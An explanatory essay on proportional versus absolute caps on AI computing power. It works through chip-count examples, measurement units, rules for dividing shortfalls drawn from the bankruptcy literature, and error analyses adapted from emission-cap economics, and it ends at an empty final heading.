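# Proportional and absolute caps on compute when total capacity varies

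## How do proportional and absolute caps differ?

A cap on computing power is an upper limit on how much of it one user may hold or use. Governments set such caps for buyers of AI chips, and operators of shared computers set them for their users. A proportional cap is a fixed percentage of a measured total, so it changes when the total changes, while an absolute cap is a fixed quantity regardless of the total.

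Suppose an operator wants to limit one user to a fifth of a cluster with the capacity of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia processor that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. The operator can set a proportional cap of 20% or an absolute cap of 20,000 H100s. At first, both allow the same amount. If the operator then doubles the cluster, the proportional cap rises to 40,000 while the absolute cap stays at 20,000. If half the original cluster stops working instead, the proportional cap falls to 10,000, but the absolute cap still allows 20,000, which is now two fifths of the remaining capacity. If only 15,000 H100s' worth of capacity remains, the proportional cap allows 3,000 and the absolute cap is larger than the whole working cluster.

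| Capacity | Limit at 20% | Limit at 20,000 | The fixed limit as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20% |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| 15,000 | 3,000 | 20,000 | more than the whole |

### Notation and the crossing point

If C is capacity, the total resource available in a period, a proportional cap is sC, where s is the percentage as a fraction (0.2 here), and an absolute cap is K. In practice somebody has to measure C, and any error in that measurement affects the proportional cap but not the absolute one.

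The two caps are equal when sC = K, or C = K/s. In the example, that is 20,000 / 0.2 = 100,000. The absolute cap is stricter if capacity ends up above this point, and the proportional cap is stricter if it ends up below.

Choosing the absolute cap K also sets the crossing point, though people often don't notice this. If K is 20% of today's total, the crossing point is today's total, and any growth makes the absolute cap the tighter one. If K is set at 30,000 to allow some headroom, the crossing point is 150,000, and capacity must grow by half before the absolute cap becomes stricter than 20%.

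How much the user consumes also depends on demand. If the user wants an amount D and nobody else is competing for the machines, use under the proportional cap is the smaller of D and sC. Under the absolute cap it is the smallest of D, K and C, because the user cannot use more than the whole cluster even when K is larger. A cap is binding when it holds the user below what they would otherwise use. For a user who wants 12,000, neither cap binds at a capacity of 100,000 or 200,000, even though the two limits differ by 20,000 at the higher capacity. At 50,000, the proportional cap binds because it limits the user to 10,000, but the absolute cap still does not.

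### Caps, entitlements, stocks and flows

None of these limits guarantees the user any chips, whereas an entitlement is an amount or share that the operator has promised. In the last row of the table, where 15,000 chips are working, an operator who had promised a user 20,000 would have broken that promise and might owe compensation, but an operator who had only capped the user at 20,000 would have broken no promise.

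Caps also differ from entitlements in that they can total more than 100% of capacity. An operator can cap ten users at 20% each because a cap doesn't promise that all ten can use their full share at once. Ten entitlements of 20% would promise twice the cluster's capacity. Caps alone therefore don't determine who gets less when users together want more than is available, so the operator needs a further rule, such as equal percentage cuts or a ranking of users. Words like "quota" and "allocation" can mean either a cap or an entitlement, so anyone reading a rule that uses them has to check which is meant.

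A second ambiguity is whether the limit applies to a stock or a flow. Chips owned are a stock, which an inspector could count on a given day. Computation done over a year is a flow, usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. An H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10^15 FLOP a second at 8-bit precision. Running all year at 40% of that peak (an assumed but plausible rate), 20,000 H100s would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4, a large language model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

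A yearly cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a cap of 20,000 chips allow about the same computation over a full year, but only the chip cap limits how much the user can run at once. Under the yearly cap, the user could run 80,000 chips for three months and then stop, which would exceed the chip cap fourfold. The proportional versions differ in the same way. Suppose the cluster runs 100,000 chips for six months and 50,000 for the next six. A 20% cap on the stock of chips falls from 20,000 to 10,000 halfway through the year. A 20% cap on the year's computation allows an average of 15,000 chips, and the user can spread that computation over the year in any way the machines allow.

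Companies rent chips to one another, so the compute a developer uses can differ from the compute it owns. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the two. A cap on owned chips would not limit a developer that rents all its chips.

### Units

A limit of 20,000 needs a unit, and for an absolute cap the unit largely decides how the cap ages.

Chips are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, instead measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is worth about 2.3 H100-equivalents, while the A100, Nvidia's previous generation, is worth about 0.32 in Epoch AI's quarterly sales table. A cap of 20,000 chips could therefore allow 6,300 H100-equivalents or 46,000, depending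 on which chip the user buys, so a user under such a cap has a strong reason to buy the newest one. Computing power can also grow much faster than the number of chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% in units while their computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit width of the numbers it works on. For the H100, that is 1,980 × 8, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit width keeps a chip from scoring twice as high merely because it works on numbers half as long. Under the licence application instructions reproduced by CustomsMobile, exporters state the total TPP of all the chips in a product. TPP and H100-equivalents rank most chips similarly,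 as Epoch AI notes, because peak speed usually falls in proportion as bit width rises.

Both figures come from a specification sheet and leave out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for agentic inference, where a finished model works through long tasks for its users. Epoch AI has built a separate index for that work. The total capacity of all AI chips ever sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026 when measured by peak 8-bit operations, and 4.6-fold when measured by the inference index. The Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about the larger number: when Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half the calculated throughput. Peak operations are the older and cruder measure, but they can be computed without modeling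 a workload.

Megawatts measure the electricity that chips draw. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw up to 14 megawatts, and the whole site needs about twice that to run servers, networking and cooling as well. Electricity use is hard to hide, and utilities already meter it. But chips get more efficient, so a fixed cap in megawatts allows more computing power over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI's computing fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet's computing power grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Power therefore grew between nine and ten times and computing power about 17 times, which means each megawatt under a cap would have allowed about 80% more computing power at the end of those two years than at the start.

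The choice of unit affects proportional caps less than absolute caps. If the user runs the same mix of chips as everyone else, 20% of the chips is also 20% of the megawatts and 20% of the TPP. The unit matters when the user's chips are newer or older than average.

### Why capacity changes

Growth comes mainly from new chips, which arrive at any one site in batches. Epoch AI's record of the largest AI data centres lists Colossus 1, built by xAI, at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. This is the same doubling as in the table above, and it took under six months. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, grew from 300,000 to about 690,000 in the nine months to March 2026.

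Hardware failure, by contrast, reduces capacity. Chips can fail individually, and a failed network switch or cooling loop can idle a whole group of working chips. Chips also wear out, probably after three to six years, according to Epoch AI. This barely affects the world total because most existing chips are recent, but a cluster whose chips were all bought in one year will lose them at about the same time.

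Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (April 2026) lists power availability and grid constraints among the limits on compute supply, along with shortages of memory and chip-making capacity. By one count in Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025. The same article cites an analyst, Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis, who says there are too few chips to fill the data centres now being built. Power and chips can both be in short supply, because each site's usable capacity is limited by whichever input is scarcer there. A count of delivered chips can therefore overstate how many are running.

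Changes in trade rules can cut one country's supply while the world total keeps rising. In October 2023 the US government widened its controls on advanced chips through the Federal Register rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia had been selling two reduced models, the A800 and H800, in the Chinese market. Epoch AI estimates that it sold about 85,000 of them in the third quarter of 2023, 29,000 in the fourth and none after that. In the first quarter of 2024 it sold about 139,000 units of a weaker replacement, the H20. That was more chips than in the third quarter of 2023, but their combined computing capacity had fallen from about 66,000 to 21,000 H100-equivalents. A cap of 20% of new supply would therefore have risen if it was measured in chips and fallen if it was measured in H100-equivalents.

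### Growth and fluctuation

The world's stock of AI computing capacity, measured in peak 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, which is the most useful single figure for the trend. The figure is uncertain because chip companies do not publish exact sales, and most of Epoch AI's estimates have a range of about a factor of two from bottom to top. A separate Epoch AI series shows similar growth, with the computing power of the chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or doubling every nine months. If sales grow at a steady exponential rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the stock had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, but that period includes the rush of 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold.

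If a total capacity of 100,000 grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, a 20% cap allows 52,000 after one year and about 135,000 after two. An absolute cap of 20,000 still allows 20,000, which is 7.7% of the total after one year and 3% after two. If capacity instead grew by a factor of 3.3 each year, the proportional cap would allow about 218,000 after two years, so a modest disagreement about the growth rate considerably changes the prediction of what 20% will permit.

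Growth fluctuates around this trend. Nvidia's combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell by about 14% in the last quarter of 2024, from 791,000 to 681,000, as the first next-generation chips came to market. The growth rate of quarterly additions may also have declined slightly since 2024, though Epoch AI calls the evidence statistically insignificant and says a lull between chip generations could also explain it. Sales add to the stock of chips even in a quarter when they fall. World capacity would shrink only if chips failed, were retired or lost power faster than new ones arrived, and at growth of 2.6 times a year, the industry would replace a 10% loss in about 40 days.

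A single cluster, by contrast, can stay the same size for a year, lose half its power in an afternoon and double in size the following spring. So over the next few years, a cap set as a share of the world's computing power will differ from a fixed cap mainly by rising above it, but for a cap on one company or one site, the lower rows of the table are as likely to matter as the top one.

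## Who loses when total capacity falls short?

Suppose three users, X, Y and Z, rent all of a 100,000-chip cluster. Their contracts entitle them to 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 chips, and each needs its full amount. A power fault then leaves only 60,000 chips working. The operator cannot keep all three promises, and if the contracts state only amounts, it needs a second rule for dividing the shortfall.

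If the contracts had instead promised 50%, 30% and 20% of working capacity, X would get 30,000 chips, Y 18,000 and Z 12,000. Shares that add up to 100% never exceed the available capacity. In effect, they include a rule for shortfalls called pro rata division, under which every user loses the same percentage.

If capacity grows to 150,000 chips, the proportional shares would allow the three users 75,000, 45,000 and 30,000. The fixed entitlements would still total 100,000, leaving 50,000 chips that the operator can sell or keep as a reserve. If it keeps them, a third of the cluster can fail before any user loses a chip. A user with a fixed entitlement therefore gives up growth in return for protection against failures, but that protection runs out once capacity falls below the total of the entitlements.

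Absolute caps produce the same conflict when every user wants its full cap.

### The claims problem

Economists call this the claims problem, or the bankruptcy problem, because the usual example is a failed firm that owes its creditors more than it has. Its formal study began with O'Neill's *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (1980), published in a journal in 1982. Thomson's *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (2014) surveys the large literature that followed. In the standard model, each user has a known claim, and the claims add up to at least the available capacity. For any such capacity and set of claims, a rule divides all the capacity among the users, giving each no less than zero and no more than their claim. The same model applies to farmers sharing a river in a dry year and to data centres in a power shortage.

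Counting in thousands of chips, the claims here are 50, 30 and 20, and capacity is 60.

Under pro rata, a user with claim c gets λc, where λ is the fraction that makes the awards add up to capacity. Here λ is 0.6, so the awards are 30, 18 and 12. *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (2023) describes pro rata as the rule people use most often in practice.

Equal awards (in full, constrained equal awards) gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. Each user gets the smaller of their claim c and a common limit λ. Here λ is now 20, so Z loses nothing and X loses 30.

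The equal-losses rule splits the shortfall of 40 evenly, taking 13.3 from each user and leaving them about 36.7, 16.7 and 6.7. A user whose claim is smaller than the common loss gets nothing, and the others absorb the difference.

A priority rule ranks the users and fills their claims in order. If X is first and Z is last, X gets 50, Y gets 10 and Z gets 0. In the reverse order, Z and Y get everything they claimed and X gets 10.

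The Talmud rule combines equal awards and equal losses. If capacity is below half the total claims, the operator divides the capacity equally but gives nobody more than half their claim. If capacity is above half, the operator divides the loss equally but takes no more than half of anyone's claim. Here Z reaches its limit at 10, so the losses are 15, 15 and 10, and the awards are 35, 15 and 10.

Comparing the users in pairs shows the reasoning behind this allocation. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, justified the rule by the Talmudic principle that two people should split equally only the part that both of them claim. X and Y together receive 50. Y claims only 30 of that and so concedes 20 to X, while X concedes nothing. They split the contested 30 equally, so X gets 35 and Y gets 15. The same calculation reproduces the allocations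 for X and Z, who share 45, and for Y and Z, who share 25.

| Rule | Awards to X, Y and Z at capacity 60 | Awards at capacity 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | 30, 18, 12 | 15, 9, 6 |
| Equal awards | 20, 20, 20 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Equal losses | 36.7, 16.7, 6.7 | 25, 5, 0 |
| Priority (X, then Y, then Z) | 50, 10, 0 | 30, 0, 0 |
| Talmud | 35, 15, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |

When 60,000 chips are working, the same contract for 20,000 can provide anywhere from none to all 20,000, depending on a rule that the contract may not specify. Compared with pro rata, equal losses favour large users and equal awards favour small ones. The Talmud rule favours large users in a mild shortage and small users in a severe one.

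### Further cuts

Under all five rules, nobody gains when the total shrinks. Economists call this property endowment monotonicity, and some sensible-looking alternatives lack it. Suppose the operator serves only whole claims and picks the combination that uses the most chips. At a capacity of 80 it serves X and Y, whose claims add up to 80. At 70 it serves X and Z. Z would then benefit if 10,000 chips failed, so it would have an incentive to disable chips if it had access to the machines.

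A second property, composition down, concerns cuts made in stages. Capacity might fall from 100 to 60 on Monday and to 30 on Tuesday. The operator can divide Tuesday's 30 according to the original contracts, or treat Monday's awards as the new claims and divide according to those. A rule has composition down if both methods give the same result. Pro rata has this property, since Monday's awards of 30, 18 and 12 fall to 15, 9 and 6 under both methods. Equal awards, equal losses and priority also have it.

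The Talmud rule fails because its awards at a capacity of 30 depend on the baseline. Applied to the original claims, it gives 10 each. Applied to Monday's awards of 35, 15 and 10, it gives 17.5, 7.5 and 5, half of each award, because 30 is half of Monday's total. X would gain 7,500 chips from the change of baseline, so the users would have reason to argue over whether they were in one shortage or two. Thomson also describes composition up, the mirror-image property for capacity that returns in instalments. In this example, the Talmud rule fails that too, and the other four rules pass.

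### Splitting and merging

Users can also change who the claimants are. Under equal awards at a capacity of 60, X, Y and Z each get 20. If X sets up a second company and splits its claim of 50 into two claims of 25, each of the four claimants gets 15. X's total rises from 20 to 30, and Y and Z each lose 5.

Under equal losses, users can instead gain by merging. Y and Z get 16.7 and 6.7 separately, a total of 23.3. If they merge, their combined claim of 50 equals X's, and the merged company gets 30. Under the priority rule, Z can gain by passing its claim to X, which is first in the queue. *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (de Frutos, 1999) shows that users can exploit the Talmud rule by splitting when capacity is below half the total claims and by merging when it is above.

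This can work without forming or dissolving any companies. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, give an example with claims of 1, 3 and 3 and a total of 6 to divide. Under equal awards, the claimants get 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If one of the larger claimants transfers one unit of its claim to the smallest, the claims become 2, 2 and 3 and everyone gets 2. Together, the two claimants involved in the transfer now get 4 instead of 3.5, so a side payment can leave both better off. Cloud companies that already rent chips to one another could easily arrange such a transfer.

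None of these manoeuvres works under pro rata, because a group's combined award depends only on its combined claim. De Frutos proved that it is the only rule under which users never gain by splitting or merging claims. The numbers above show the idea of the proof. If X, Y and Z split their claims into pieces of 10, there are ten identical claims. Under a rule that nobody can exploit, identical claims must receive identical awards, so each piece gets a tenth of the 60, or 6. Merging the pieces again must not change anyone's total, so X, with five pieces, gets 30, Y gets 18 and Z gets 12, which is the pro rata result. For claims that do not divide into equal pieces, the proof bounds the award between those of slightly smaller and slightly larger claims that do.

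The theorem took its present form over several papers. O'Neill's version required that the rule also treat equal claimants alike, vary continuously with the claims at some point, and give the same result when someone with a claim of zero joins. Youngsub Chun showed that the condition about zero claims was unnecessary. De Frutos replaced the conditions on equal treatment and continuity with the requirement that no award be negative. Ju and colleagues showed that it is enough that no pair gains by merging and no single user gains by splitting in two, provided that the awards use up the whole capacity and satisfy a weak limit on how extreme they can become, which any rule without negative awards meets. Their version needs a rule that covers every way of distributing the same total of claims, and it needs at least three potential claimants, where the earlier papers assumed infinitely many. *Non-manipulability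 by clones in bankruptcy problems* (Calleja et al., 2022) showed that for claims in positive rational numbers, which would include any whole number of chips, ruling out merging and splitting by identical claimants is enough.

When claims come in several kinds, such as old and new chips, the theorem of Ju and colleagues requires division to be proportional within each kind, but the operator must decide how much weight each kind carries.

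The theorem also matters less if users can manipulate in only one direction. De Frutos notes that a bank can split its claim among subsidiaries, while some other creditors can only merge theirs. Users never gain by splitting under equal losses or by merging under equal awards. An operator that can trace the ownership of shell companies might reasonably choose equal awards, although tracing costs money and a company facing a cap on research compute would have its own reasons to split.

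### The case against pro rata

A rule that protects against splitting can still reward lying. If Z needs 20 but claims 40, total claims rise to 120 and everyone gets half of what they claim. Z then receives the 20 it needed, while X falls from 30 to 25 and Y from 18 to 15. X and Y would soon learn to exaggerate too. Ashlagi and colleagues showed in 2012 that if there is no charge or penalty for larger claims and everyone faces the same ceiling on claims, then in equilibrium each user gets an equal share of the total, or the ceiling if that is smaller. Their result covers pro rata and the other rules that use up the capacity, treat equal claims equally and never give a larger claim less. In the example, all three users would claim 60 and get 20, whatever they needed.

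An operator can make false claims expensive by demanding evidence and fining liars, but honest users also bear the cost of providing evidence. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, worked out when this leads users to claim truthfully. A user compares the cost of claiming one more unit with the extra award it brings. Under pro rata, the extra award is roughly capacity times the other users' claims, divided by the square of total claims. At the true claims, this is 0.3 for X and 0.48 for Z, but in other cases it can be close to zero or close to one. The system therefore guarantees honest claims only if proving a true unit costs nothing and claiming a false one costs at least as much as the unit is worth.

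Equal awards fails the same test, as does equal losses with three or more claimants. A variant of the Talmud rule keeps claimants honest across the widest range of costs. It switches from equal awards to equal losses when capacity reaches 1/N of total claims, where N is the number of claimants. With three claimants, it works as long as proving a true unit costs at most a third of the unit's value and claiming a false one costs at least two thirds.

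That verdict on equal awards assumes that every extra unit is worth having, which is true of money but may not be true of computing power. At a capacity of 60, no user can get more than 20 under equal awards by exaggerating. At 90, Z gets its full 20 and could get 30 by claiming 30, but the extra 10,000 chips are useful only if Z can run something on them or rent them out. Inflated orders are a familiar problem for manufacturers who ration scarce goods among retailers. Yamamoto (2024), in *A Certain Notion of Strategy Freedom under Retail Competition in Claims Problems*, formulates a condition that removes the incentive to inflate orders, and shows that this condition, together with some standard ones, singles out a version of equal awards in which claimants can carry different weights. If resale is difficult, equal awards protects better against exaggeration, while pro rata protects better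 against splitting. Contracts signed before the shortage help with exaggeration under any rule, because a user who reserves too much has to pay for it in ordinary times.

Pro rata also makes no allowance for minimum needs. A modest standard called the reasonable lower bound requires that each of N users get at least 1/N of their claim, or 1/N of capacity if that is smaller. At a capacity of 30, the minimum is 10 each for X and Y and 6.7 for Z. Pro rata gives Y only 9 and Z only 6, and equal losses leaves Z with nothing. Equal awards and the Talmud rule meet the standard.

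An operator could first guarantee each user a floor, then divide the rest in proportion to the remaining claims. With a floor of 15 and a capacity of 60, the three floors use 45. The remaining claims are 35, 15 and 5, and dividing the last 15 in proportion to them brings the totals to about 24.5, 19.1 and 16.4. But a floor for each user again rewards companies for splitting, since a company that splits in two gets two floors.

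Some work cannot run at all on a reduced share. Suppose each user has a job that needs at least 80% of its claim. A pro rata cut to 60% stops all three jobs, and none of the 60,000 available chips does useful work. The operator could instead use 50,000 chips to serve either Y and Z in full or X alone. The main advantage of a priority rule is that some users are served in full, and drawing the order by lot makes it less unfair. Averaged over all six possible orders, X gets 31,700 chips, Y 16,700 and Z 11,700, which is very close to pro rata, but in any one draw at most one user gets only part of a claim. O'Neill proposed allocating these averages directly, which is known as the random arrival rule. Whoever draws last in a lottery still gets little or nothing that time, so the lottery suits shortages that recur often enough for luck to even out.

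Experiments suggest that people's sense of fairness varies with the setting. Thomson reports a 2009 study by Bosmans and Schokkaert in which people tended to favour proportional division when a bankrupt firm had to repay its investors, and equal division when a pension fund could not pay what it had promised. Commercial customers of a data centre look more like the investors, while universities sharing a public cluster may be closer to the pension fund's members.

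### When claims or supply are uncertain in advance

The standard model assumes that the shortage has already happened and every number is known. In practice, users decide how much to reserve before they know what will fail, and the shortfall rule determines how much risk each of them carries. If capacity is equally likely to be 100 or 60, Z gets 20 either way under equal awards and carries no risk. Under the priority rule, X gets 50 either way, while Z gets 20 if capacity is 100 and nothing if it is 60.

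Users who understand how shortfalls are divided will adjust their reservations. Arzu Kıbrıs and Özgür Kıbrıs (2013), whose work Thomson summarises, modelled investors who choose how much to put into a firm that may fail. They compared rules that mix pro rata division with either equal awards or equal losses. Giving pro rata more weight raised total investment in mixtures with equal awards and lowered it in mixtures with equal losses, probably because equal losses protects large claims best and equal awards protects them least. If compute reservations behave like these investments, equal losses would encourage users to reserve the most, which an operator who expects frequent failures may not want.

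Pro rata does well when providers compete. In a model by Emin Karagözoğlu, two firms compete for investors, and each announces in advance whether it will use pro rata, equal awards or equal losses if it fails. Both firms choosing pro rata is an equilibrium, and under certain conditions it is the only one. Habis and Herings (2013), however, examined which divisions of an uncertain supply are stable against groups that might break away and share their own resources. Equal awards was stable, but pro rata, equal losses and the Talmud rule were not. Karagözoğlu's model seems closer to commercial cloud providers, whose customers choose between them in advance, while Habis and Herings's model seems closer to a cluster whose users own the machines jointly and could take them elsewhere.

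## Which cap comes closer to the right limit under uncertainty?

Like a user reserving chips, whoever writes a cap has to choose a number before knowing how much capacity there will be, and often without knowing the right limit. Suppose the operator could later work out the user's ideal limit, q*, once all the facts were known. The proportional and absolute caps will usually both differ from q*, and the better cap is the one closer to it.

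Economists commonly score an error by its square, so a cap that is 2,000 chips from the right limit counts as four times as bad as one that is 1,000 away. This suits cases where each additional chip of error does more damage than the one before. It also treats a cap that is too loose as no worse than one that is too tight by the same amount, which is questionable when the aim is safety.

Suppose that, across possible futures, capacity averages 100,000 H100s with a standard deviation of 30,000, and the ideal limit averages 20,000 with a standard deviation of 4,000. An absolute cap of 20,000 H100s and a proportional cap of 20% then both match the ideal limit on average.

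### The condition

The absolute cap is fixed at 20,000, so its error is the difference between 20,000 and the ideal limit. Its expected squared error is 4,000², or 16 million.

The proportional cap moves with capacity. Its standard deviation, A, is 20% of 30,000, or 6,000. Let B be the standard deviation of the ideal limit, 4,000, and let ρ be the correlation between capacity and the ideal limit, which is 1 if they move in lockstep, 0 if they have no linear relationship and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The proportional cap's expected squared error is

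A² + B² − 2ρAB.

The first term is the cap's variation due to capacity, and the last is the benefit of moving in the same direction as the ideal limit. The proportional cap comes closer to the ideal limit if the benefit exceeds the first term, which means 2ρAB > A², or ρ > A/(2B). Here the correlation must exceed 6,000/8,000, or 0.75.

A more general version uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is 0.3 for capacity and 0.2 for the ideal limit. Since both caps average 20,000, A/B equals the ratio of these coefficients, 1.5. A proportional cap that is right on average therefore beats an absolute one when the correlation exceeds half the ratio of capacity's coefficient to the ideal limit's. If capacity's coefficient is more than twice the ideal limit's, the required correlation is above 1 and the absolute cap always wins.

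| Correlation | Absolute cap | Proportional cap | Best linear mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 52 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 28 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 8.8 | 3 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 0 |

*Expected squared error, in millions.*

Even at a correlation of 1, the proportional cap has an error of 4 million, because it moves by 6,000 when the ideal limit moves by 4,000. The last column comes from a cap of the form a + rC, a fixed amount plus a percentage of capacity. The error is smallest when r is the slope of the regression line that predicts the ideal limit from capacity, which is ρ × 4,000/30,000. At a correlation of 0.9, the best mix is 12% of capacity plus 8,000 chips, the fixed amount that keeps the average cap at 20,000. The remaining error is the part of the ideal limit's variation that cannot be predicted from capacity, (1 − ρ²)B², or about 3 million.

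The slope also explains the "half" in the condition. At a correlation of 0.75, the ideal cap rises by 10 chips for every 100 added to capacity. The absolute cap doesn't rise, and the proportional cap rises by 20. Both differ from the ideal rise by 10 chips, so their errors are equal.

*Indexed Regulation* (Newell and Pizer, 2008) derives a rearranged form of the condition above for pollution limits. Its model assumes that the marginal costs and benefits of pollution are linear, so the loss from a wrong limit is proportional to the squared error. In this model, a limit tied to an index, such as economic output, beats a fixed limit when the ratio of the two coefficients of variation, divided by the correlation, is less than about two. The threshold is approximate because the regulator can choose the percentage with the smallest expected error, even if it is slightly wrong on average. At a correlation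 of 0.9, that percentage is 19.3%, which lowers the error from 8.8 to 8.3 million. Choosing the percentage this way also lowers the correlation needed to beat the absolute cap from 0.75 to about 0.73.

### When the ideal limit follows capacity

The correlation depends mostly on the purpose of the cap. Suppose a government wants to stop a user from training a model above a certain size because it thinks such a model would be dangerous. The danger depends on how much computation the user can do, which a new data centre elsewhere does not change. The correlation is then near zero, and in the example the proportional cap's expected squared error is more than three times the absolute cap's.

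If the operator instead wants to keep one user from dominating a shared cluster, the ideal limit is a share of capacity. When that limit is exactly 20% of working capacity, the correlation is 1, the two coefficients of variation are equal and the proportional cap has no error. The same is true if the operator wants a constant ratio, such as one chip for testing models for every four used to train them.

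Regulators often have more than one purpose. A regulator worried about both the size of the largest possible training run and one company's lead over its rivals would want a limit that rose with total capacity, but less than proportionally. The safe amount of compute for any one developer could also fall as the total grew, if a larger world stock of chips made each dangerous model easier to copy and run. A proportional cap would then move in the wrong direction.

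A proportional cap has an advantage over an absolute one only when capacity and the ideal limit depart from their forecasts in the same direction. If both grow every year, they will look strongly correlated, but the operator can write expected growth into a schedule of absolute caps, with a higher number for each year. In *Absolute vs. Intensity-Based Emission Caps*, Ellerman and Sue Wing (2003) point out that a series of emission caps of either kind can follow any planned path, and that the two have identical effects if every forecast is right.

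### Mixed rules

Ellerman and Sue Wing write the linear mix as a weighted average of the two caps, (1 − η)K + ηsC, where η is the degree of indexing. The cap is absolute at η = 0 and proportional at η = 1. The mix of 8,000 chips plus 12% of capacity corresponds to η = 0.6. In *Absolute versus Intensity Limits for CO2 Emission Control*, Sue Wing, Ellerman and Song show that some small degree of indexing beats an absolute cap whenever the correlation is positive. But Newell and Pizer found few examples, if any, of such mixtures in actual regulation. A likely reason is that a regulator would have to estimate and defend the slope, while a cap of 20% or 20,000 chips is easy to state.

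A simpler combination applies whichever cap is lower. In the example, the user gets 20% of capacity when capacity is at most 100,000 and a flat 20,000 when it is higher. If capacity and the ideal limit are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the expected squared error is 12.4 million, midway between the errors of the two caps. But the combined cap is usually too tight, exceeding the ideal limit about 17% of the time, compared with half the time for either cap alone. It also lowers the average limit to about 17,600, so the rule makes sense when a cap that is too loose does much more harm than one that is too tight.

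A floor under a proportional cap keeps the limit from falling too low. With a floor of 12,000 chips, a 20% cap stops falling once capacity drops below 60,000, which helps a user whose work cannot run on less. In a severe shortage, however, the floor lets a user take far more than the intended 20%. When 15,000 chips are working, a limit of 12,000 is 80% of them.

The operator can also apply the percentage to a rolling average of capacity. If capacity varies independently from quarter to quarter around a steady mean, averaging the current quarter with the previous three halves the standard deviation but also weakens the correlation with this quarter's ideal limit. When the correlation between current capacity and the ideal limit is 0.9, averaging raises the expected squared error from 8.8 to 14.2 million. When it is 0.5, averaging lowers the error from 28 to 19 million, because most of the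 variation it removes is noise, but the absolute cap still does better at 16 million. If capacity has a trend, the average lags behind it. With growth of 2.6 times a year, the four-quarter average is about 72% of current capacity, so a nominal 20% cap allows only 14.5% of current capacity. After a sudden loss of half the cluster, the same cap allows 35% of what remains.

Two other devices soften the cap's effects without changing the cap itself. A safety valve lets users exceed the cap for a set fee, which limits the cost of complying to that fee. Banking and borrowing let users save unused allowance for later or draw on next year's. Marschinski and Edenhofer (2010), in *Revisiting the Case for Intensity Targets*, think that an absolute cap with banking and borrowing would probably keep the yearly burden of cutting emissions steadier than indexing would. This approach suits compute better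 if the danger comes from total use over several years than if it comes from how much a user can run at once, because saved allowance lets a user run more at once.

### Thresholds, better algorithms and other complications

The squared error may be a poor guide if harm jumps at a threshold. Suppose a user could do something catastrophic with 25,000 chips. An absolute cap of 20,000 chips always prevents this, but a 20% cap allows it whenever capacity exceeds 125,000 chips, which has a probability of about 20% if capacity is normally distributed. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) gives a similar reason for preferring fixed emission caps for keeping warming below a threshold, because limits tied to economic activity leave total emissions uncertain. If nobody knows where the threshold is, the operator should also set the absolute cap well below its best guess of the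 threshold.

Thresholds can also be relative. If the worry is that one user might control more than half the cluster, the 20% cap always prevents this, while the absolute cap fails if capacity drops below 40,000, which has a probability of only about 2% in the example.

Even without a jump, harm that rises steeply favours the absolute cap. In Newell and Pizer's model, the ideal limit moves less in response to cost changes when marginal harm is steeper. The limit's coefficient of variation is then lower, so a proportional cap needs a higher correlation between the ideal limit and total capacity to outperform an absolute cap.

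Better algorithms lower the safe limit over time, because they let a developer do more with the same chips. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve the computing power needed for a dangerous model every year. If the safe limit is 20,000 today, it will be 10,000 next year. An absolute cap that stays at 20,000 will then be twice the safe amount. If capacity grows 2.6-fold, a 20% cap will allow 52,000, more than five times the safe amount. Both caps are now too high on average, and the square of that average error adds to each cap's expected squared error. An absolute cap can follow a declining schedule, but setting the schedule requires a forecast of algorithmic progress, which is harder to measure than the number of chips. A regulator could also lower a percentage cap each year, but would then have to forecast both capacity and algorithmic progress.

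The derivation also assumes that the capped user cannot change the total. Newell and Pizer warn that firms may expand output if they think it will earn them larger emission rights. Similarly, a company under a 20% cap could raise its limit by 2,000 chips by paying for 10,000 extra chips in someone else's data centre. This would be expensive, but a company desperate for research compute might consider it.

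### The evidence from emission caps

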